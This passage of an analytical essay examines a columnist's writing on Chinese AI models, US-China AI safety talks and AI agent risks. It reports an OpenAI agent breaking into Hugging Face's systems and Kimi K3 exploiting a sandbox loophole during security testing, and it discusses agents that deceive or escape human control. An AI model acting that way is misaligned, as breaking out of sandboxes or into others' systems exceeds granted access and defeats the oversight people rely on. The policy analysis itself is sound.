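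None of this resolves the fear about weapons. A country might reasonably want models that no foreign government can switch off and still want limits on the most dangerous ones. American lawmakers considered such limits in 2024. The ENFORCE Act, which would have let the Commerce Department ban the release of the most capable open-weight models, nearly became part of that year's defence legislation, according to a Lawfare article quoted in Muffett's *What DeepSeek r1 Means*.

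### DeepSeek V4 and the gap with American models

V4 caused much less excitement than R1. In *DeepSeek Is Running Three AI Races at Once*, Thorbecke (2026) wrote on 26 May that global markets had "shrugged". She cited an analysis by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that V4 Pro might be the most capable Chinese model so far but was about eight months behind the best American ones, and that the gap was widening. In April she had put the lag of open models at about six months and called it "surprisingly narrow". To her credit, she included the less favourable finding in the opening of the new column.

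Other estimates varied widely. DeepSeek put the lag at three to six months in its technical report, according to Fortune (2026), while the Asia Society argued that the gap between the two countries had shrunk from more than a year to two or three months. Such estimates depend heavily on which tests are used and which models are compared. The government's estimate probably deserves more weight than DeepSeek's, but an error of a few months either way would not be surprising.

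China had not caught up by late 2026. In *DeepSeek debuts multimodal language model competitive with Opus 4.8*, published in August, Deutscher (2026) compared DeepSeek's latest release with a Claude model that Anthropic had already surpassed with Mythos. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) cited people in the Chinese industry who accepted that it was behind. But a lag matters less if the aim is to win users. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that cheap, open models can spread quickly without being the best, especially in poorer countries. Thorbecke had made much the same case from Shanghai.

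Her 2025 prediction about chips has come partly true. DeepSeek still trained V4 on Nvidia chips, but Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, confirmed that its Ascend systems could run the model, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*. AI Proem's *What DeepSeek V4 means for Huawei and Nvidia* therefore warned against concluding that China could train frontier models entirely on its own chips. Supply also remains a limit on running models. DeepSeek has told customers that how far V4 Pro's price can fall depends on how fast Huawei can produce its Ascend 950 systems, China AI Dispatch's *The Week the Race Happened* reported. The export controls have encouraged a domestic alternative, as Thorbecke said they would, but so far they have also kept computing power scarce.

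## Columns on AI risk and on safety talks between the US and China

Thorbecke has written about the dangers of AI since her first months at Bloomberg. At first she mostly covered harms that had already happened. By autumn 2026 she was writing about AI systems that act on their own and what the US and China could do about them together.

### Deepfakes, regulation and friendly robots

The Japan Times (2024) published her column on sexual deepfakes, realistic fake images made with AI, on 13 September 2024. People in South Korea were making them from school photos, selfies and military headshots of women and girls they knew. One channel on the messaging app Telegram reportedly had more than 220,000 participants, and many of the victims were minors. Bae (2025), in *The paradox of digital safety*, cited an analysis by the company Security Hero finding that more than half of all deepfake pornographic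 videos online featured South Korean women.

Thorbecke proposed that the industry creating the technology develop safeguards, according to the summary on The Japan Times author page. Safeguards would probably stop only some of the abuse, since anyone can remove them from an open model. This is a difficulty for her proposal because she favours such models.

Later that month, in a column in the Taipei Times (2024), she argued for regulation. OpenAI had just released models that could reason through problems, and acknowledged that they raised the risk of someone misusing AI to create biological weapons. The United States still had no federal law on AI. Opponents of regulation said it would let China win the AI race, and Thorbecke replied that China was advancing quickly under much heavier rules. China's 2022 deepfake rules protected people whose likeness others used without consent, and required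 labels on altered material. Developers of generative AI had to tell the government how they trained their algorithms and pass safety tests, though the tests partly checked whether the output agreed with "socialist values". Regulators had also dropped some of the most daunting requirements after hearing from the industry.

She wanted American lawmakers to borrow China's method but not its censorship. She thought they should pass narrow laws against known harms and work with companies on guardrails for "far-off existential dangers". China's example shows that strict rules and fast progress can coexist, though Chinese companies might have advanced faster without the rules. After prominent AI scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for global cooperation to prevent a loss of control over AI, Thorbecke noted that many people thought such warnings were wrong, but wrote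 that the risks "seem too high to entirely write them off".

Thorbecke's June 2025 column *Make the robot your colleague, not overlord*, which The Japan Times (2025) and NDTV carried, contrasted the "Terminator school" of AI risk with a Japanese researcher's argument that safety depends on seeking a partnership with machines. She may have had in mind *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), which was due to open for signatures a week earlier. The manifesto calls for symbiosis between humans and AIs, "protecting each other's well-being". This describes a good outcome more than a way to reach it, because developers who want an AI colleague still have to make sure it will act as a colleague should.

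It is hard to tell how far Thorbecke was persuaded. The Indian newspaper Mint ran the column as *Colleagues or overlords?* (Thorbecke, 2025), with a line below the title about "too much fear-mongering", but editors usually write such lines.

### What talks with China could achieve

In 2026 the United States and China said they would resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year halt. Thorbecke (2026) asked what would count as success in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. A reprint of the column is dated 10 September.

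Thorbecke's goals for the talks were modest, and she thought trust was unrealistic and did not want a package deal. She argued that each government needed enough "visibility" into what the other feared from AI, and what it was doing about it, that neither would use suspicion as an excuse for reckless acceleration. She also wanted the talks kept separate from economic competition, so that neither side would trade tariff truces or access to chips for promises about safety.

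The second condition reflected Beijing's suspicions. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. In July, Xi Jinping had said that AI must always be under human control but objected to "overstretching the national security concept". Thorbecke concluded that Chinese officials already took the risks seriously, and that the harder task was to persuade them that AI safety was not a way to hold China back.

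Her separation of safety from trade would be hard to maintain, because developers need the chips at issue in the trade dispute to train the most capable models. An American official who thinks export controls slow down dangerous systems will consider them safety policy, which is what Beijing fears.

Thorbecke cited the annual report of Concordia AI, a group that studies AI safety in China, as evidence that China was paying attention. The report found that official concern had shifted from what AI systems could say to what they could do. Monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety, which deals with the most capable models, had risen by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The increase shows growing interest, but it doesn't measure the quality of the papers or whether developers used them.

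Concordia also found that only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety evaluation results alongside any release in the past year. Thorbecke argued that Beijing should demand more from its industry if it wanted to help write the world's rules. She gave no equivalent count for American developers, so the figure doesn't show how Chinese developers compare with them.

She also wanted many more informal meetings, both Track 1.5 talks, which officials attend in a private capacity, and Track 2 talks, which include only non-government experts. Chinese and Western groups had held about a dozen since 2023. Companies could help by being more open. That July, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little human direction, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then called for "100x more transparency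 in AI".

Thorbecke wrote that Silicon Valley should tone down the "fearmongering" if it did not intend to act on its own warnings about AI. OpenAI's chief scientist had just advocated "voluntary slowdowns" until developers agreed on safety standards, and Anthropic had said in June that slowing down would probably be good, though any pause would be extraordinarily hard to enforce.

### The WeChat flaw and "pace the frontier"

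In *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, reprinted five days later, Thorbecke contrasted Silicon Valley's talk of extinction with an essay by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, that did not mention human extinction. Chen's greatest concern was social stability, which deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could undermine. Cyber threats came second.

Chinese readers had still heard about the American fears. A Global Times report of 10 September, translated in Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, described three Anthropic researchers who thought out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade.

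The contrast between the two countries weakened in November, when Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. The essay supports Thorbecke's earlier claim that China did not need convincing, though one essay does not set policy, and Chen's list may still be a better guide to what security officials will do.

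Her main example in the Armageddon column was a flaw in WeChat, the app that more than a billion people use to chat, pay and run businesses. Calif, a small security company in Palo Alto, had used AI tools to build an attack that could take over an account in seconds. The user would see only an incoming call from a contact. Calif reported the flaw to Tencent, WeChat's owner, before publishing its findings. Bruce Dang of Calif told Thorbecke by email that Tencent's engineers were responsive and that the problems were "quickly fixed".

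Thorbecke wrote that this cooperation had "thwarted" a disaster. That word is rather strong, since Calif had only simulated an attack and she did not mention any criminals who knew of the flaw. Her account of how smoothly the disclosure went also comes from Calif, which had an interest in the publicity. Still, an American company did help a Chinese one with an urgent security problem while their governments were barely talking.

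Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to "pace the frontier", or control the speed of AI development. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed, and more than a thousand people signed a statement of support. Thorbecke called the phrase "incredibly hollow" because few people seemed to know what it meant. She thought a vague call to slow down was a feeble response if the companies truly feared that self-improving AI would end humanity. She wanted policymakers to demand "maximum transparency" about the risks companies were already seeing, and she credited Amodei for saying that the public deserved to know. Her own demand was also vague, because she did not specify what companies should disclose, to whom or how quickly.

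The companies have since tried to be more specific. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the metric.

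Four days later, on 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour), because this can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

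"Hollow" was a fair description in September but is less fair now. Outsiders can hold companies to a limit that the companies can measure, and publishing the figures is a small example of the transparency Thorbecke asked for. But the companies do not yet agree on the measure, and they would still be slowing down "on their own terms", as she had complained.

### Chinese AI agents

Thorbecke's latest known column on the subject, and the one in which she sounds most worried, is *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, which Newsday published on 1 October. She began by saying that she had "tried to reject this cultlike deference toward all-powerful computer systems" and the claim that someone else, probably China, would build them if Silicon Valley did not. But recent incidents in the United States had made the safety of AI agents urgent, and she expected Chinese agents to cause similar trouble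 soon.

She gave several reasons. China had nearly 1,000 large language models, its industry was putting significantly more resources into agents, and even people without technical training there were eager to try them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had co-written a paper warning that agents could be "untrustworthy". During cybersecurity testing by US-based Frontier Security, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely. The number of models is weak evidence, since most are presumably not capable enough to do much damage. The Kimi test is stronger evidence, because it shows a leading Chinese model already doing the kind of thing that had alarmed Americans.

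Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that worried Americans, and suggested that its developers might need to "speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks". Developers can't easily study failures their models are too weak to produce, but by the same reasoning, everyone who is behind should hurry. Thorbecke called acceleration the wrong answer for both countries.

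Chinese policy was also changing. In September the government released AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, with an English version that Thorbecke thought was clearly aimed at Western readers. The framework warned of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI that might exceed human control. This resembles what Americans call recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems advance their own capabilities. Thorbecke cited Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argued that many in the West underestimated China's progress in this area, partly because Chinese researchers used different terms.

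By then Trump and Xi had met and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Thorbecke doubted that it would be enough. During the crisis over a Chinese spy balloon in 2023, the Pentagon had tried a similar hotline and Beijing had declined the call. Even a working hotline would be used only after something had gone wrong, and regulators might not understand the technology well enough to help. She preferred channels where companies and researchers could exchange information directly. Engineers can explain a failure better than diplomats can, but a government channel would still be needed, because only governments can assure each other that an AI-caused cyberattack was not deliberate.

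### How her view of the danger has changed

Some of Thorbecke's views have barely changed. In 2024 she wrote that using China as an excuse to avoid oversight was "not a valid argument", and in October 2026 that it was "no longer a convincing excuse" for inaction in Washington. She has also kept asking companies to address the abuse of their existing products before they talk about the distant future.

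Her view of how soon the dangers might arrive has changed more. In 2024 she called them "far-off", but by October 2026 she wrote that they were "likely a matter of time". In mid-September she still wrote of rogue agents "supposedly killing us all", but about two weeks later she urged policymakers to act before the next incident became "more than just a warning shot".

This shift is real but limited. She now expects more agents to misbehave, perhaps seriously, but she has not said that she expects humanity to lose control of AI permanently. An agent that breaks out of a test may still be far from able to cause such a loss of control. She was also responding to a few months of unusually alarming news, so her emphasis could change again in a quieter year.

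### Is a software flaw a good model for loss of control?

The WeChat disclosure succeeded for reasons that may not apply to more dangerous AI. Calif could show Tencent exactly what was wrong. Tencent controlled the software, wanted it fixed and knew how to fix it. A company whose agent deceives people may not know why it does so, and telling a rival about the behaviour does not provide a fix.

The Kimi test falls in between. A loophole in a sandbox is an ordinary software flaw that one company can usefully warn another about, but an agent that looks for loopholes will still look for others after that one is closed.

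The incentives also differ. Tencent gained from learning about a flaw in its own product, whereas an American company that explains how it controls its agents may be helping a competitor. In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said that Chinese labs saw themselves as fast followers who could "piggyback" on American work on security and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They would probably welcome more sharing, but might have less to offer in return. Even so, American companies could benefit from sharing safety methods, because a disaster involving a Chinese agent could spread beyond China.

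Thorbecke drew a cautious conclusion from the WeChat example, calling risk sharing a "baby step". She wrote that if the two countries could not cooperate on dangers they could already see, there was little hope of managing worse ones. On this view, cooperation like that in the WeChat case is necessary but not sufficient. Her position is reasonable, but security researchers have reported flaws to foreign companies for decades, so one more success is only modest evidence that governments and AI labs can do something harder.

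### Would knowing more about China slow American companies?

Thorbecke's case for talks has a more serious gap. She wrote in September that the fiercest pressure on American AI companies "comes from one another". If so, better information about China might not slow them down. OpenAI would still worry about losing customers to Anthropic, however much the US government knew about China's precautions.

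The missing step is probably regulation. Thompson set out a common argument about AI safety: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. If American lawmakers could see that China was taking precautions, they would have less reason to accept this argument and could pass rules that applied to every American company. Thorbecke never said this explicitly, but it would fit her complaint that China serves as an excuse for inaction.

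Whether better information would help depends on how sincere the fear of China is. A 2026 Common Dreams opinion article, *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, argued that the US government and large technology companies were using that fear to sell the AI buildout to Americans who were critical of it. If this is right, better information may achieve little, because evidence about China would not sway people who use the country as a sales pitch.

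Sheehan took the fear more seriously. He told Thompson that the two countries really were in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. He was more doubtful that superintelligence would give China a "decisive strategic advantage", as some American officials feared. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, being able to see what the other side is doing is not enough, because a country that sees its rival slow down still gains by racing. The two sides would need an agreement with some way to detect and punish violations.

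But the Sheehan remark that Thorbecke quoted in September suggests a milder problem. He wrote that without visibility, leaders on both sides would "understandably assume the worst" about each other. If each country would be careful as long as it knew the other was too, information could help a great deal.

It could also backfire, because an American official who learned that Qian was right about China's progress on self-improvement might well decide to speed up. Officials could misread what they saw, too. In the essay Thompson quoted, Qian argued that Chinese scientists expected human-level AI to need interaction with the physical world, while Americans were more likely to imagine a rapid explosion in software. Each country might therefore look for its own version of the danger and miss the other's. Specialists are more likely to notice such differences, which is a good argument for the expert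 meetings Thorbecke wanted.

Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, raised a blunter objection the day before the summit. If Trump asked for help in slowing AI down, Xi might tell him that Americans who feared their own AI was spinning out of control should do something about it. Thorbecke's account of the race partly supports this reply. If the main pressure comes from rivalry among American companies, Congress can pass rules to reduce it without waiting for Beijing, and American developers' lead of at least a few months leaves some room to do so. Talks with China could make such rules easier to defend but could not replace them.
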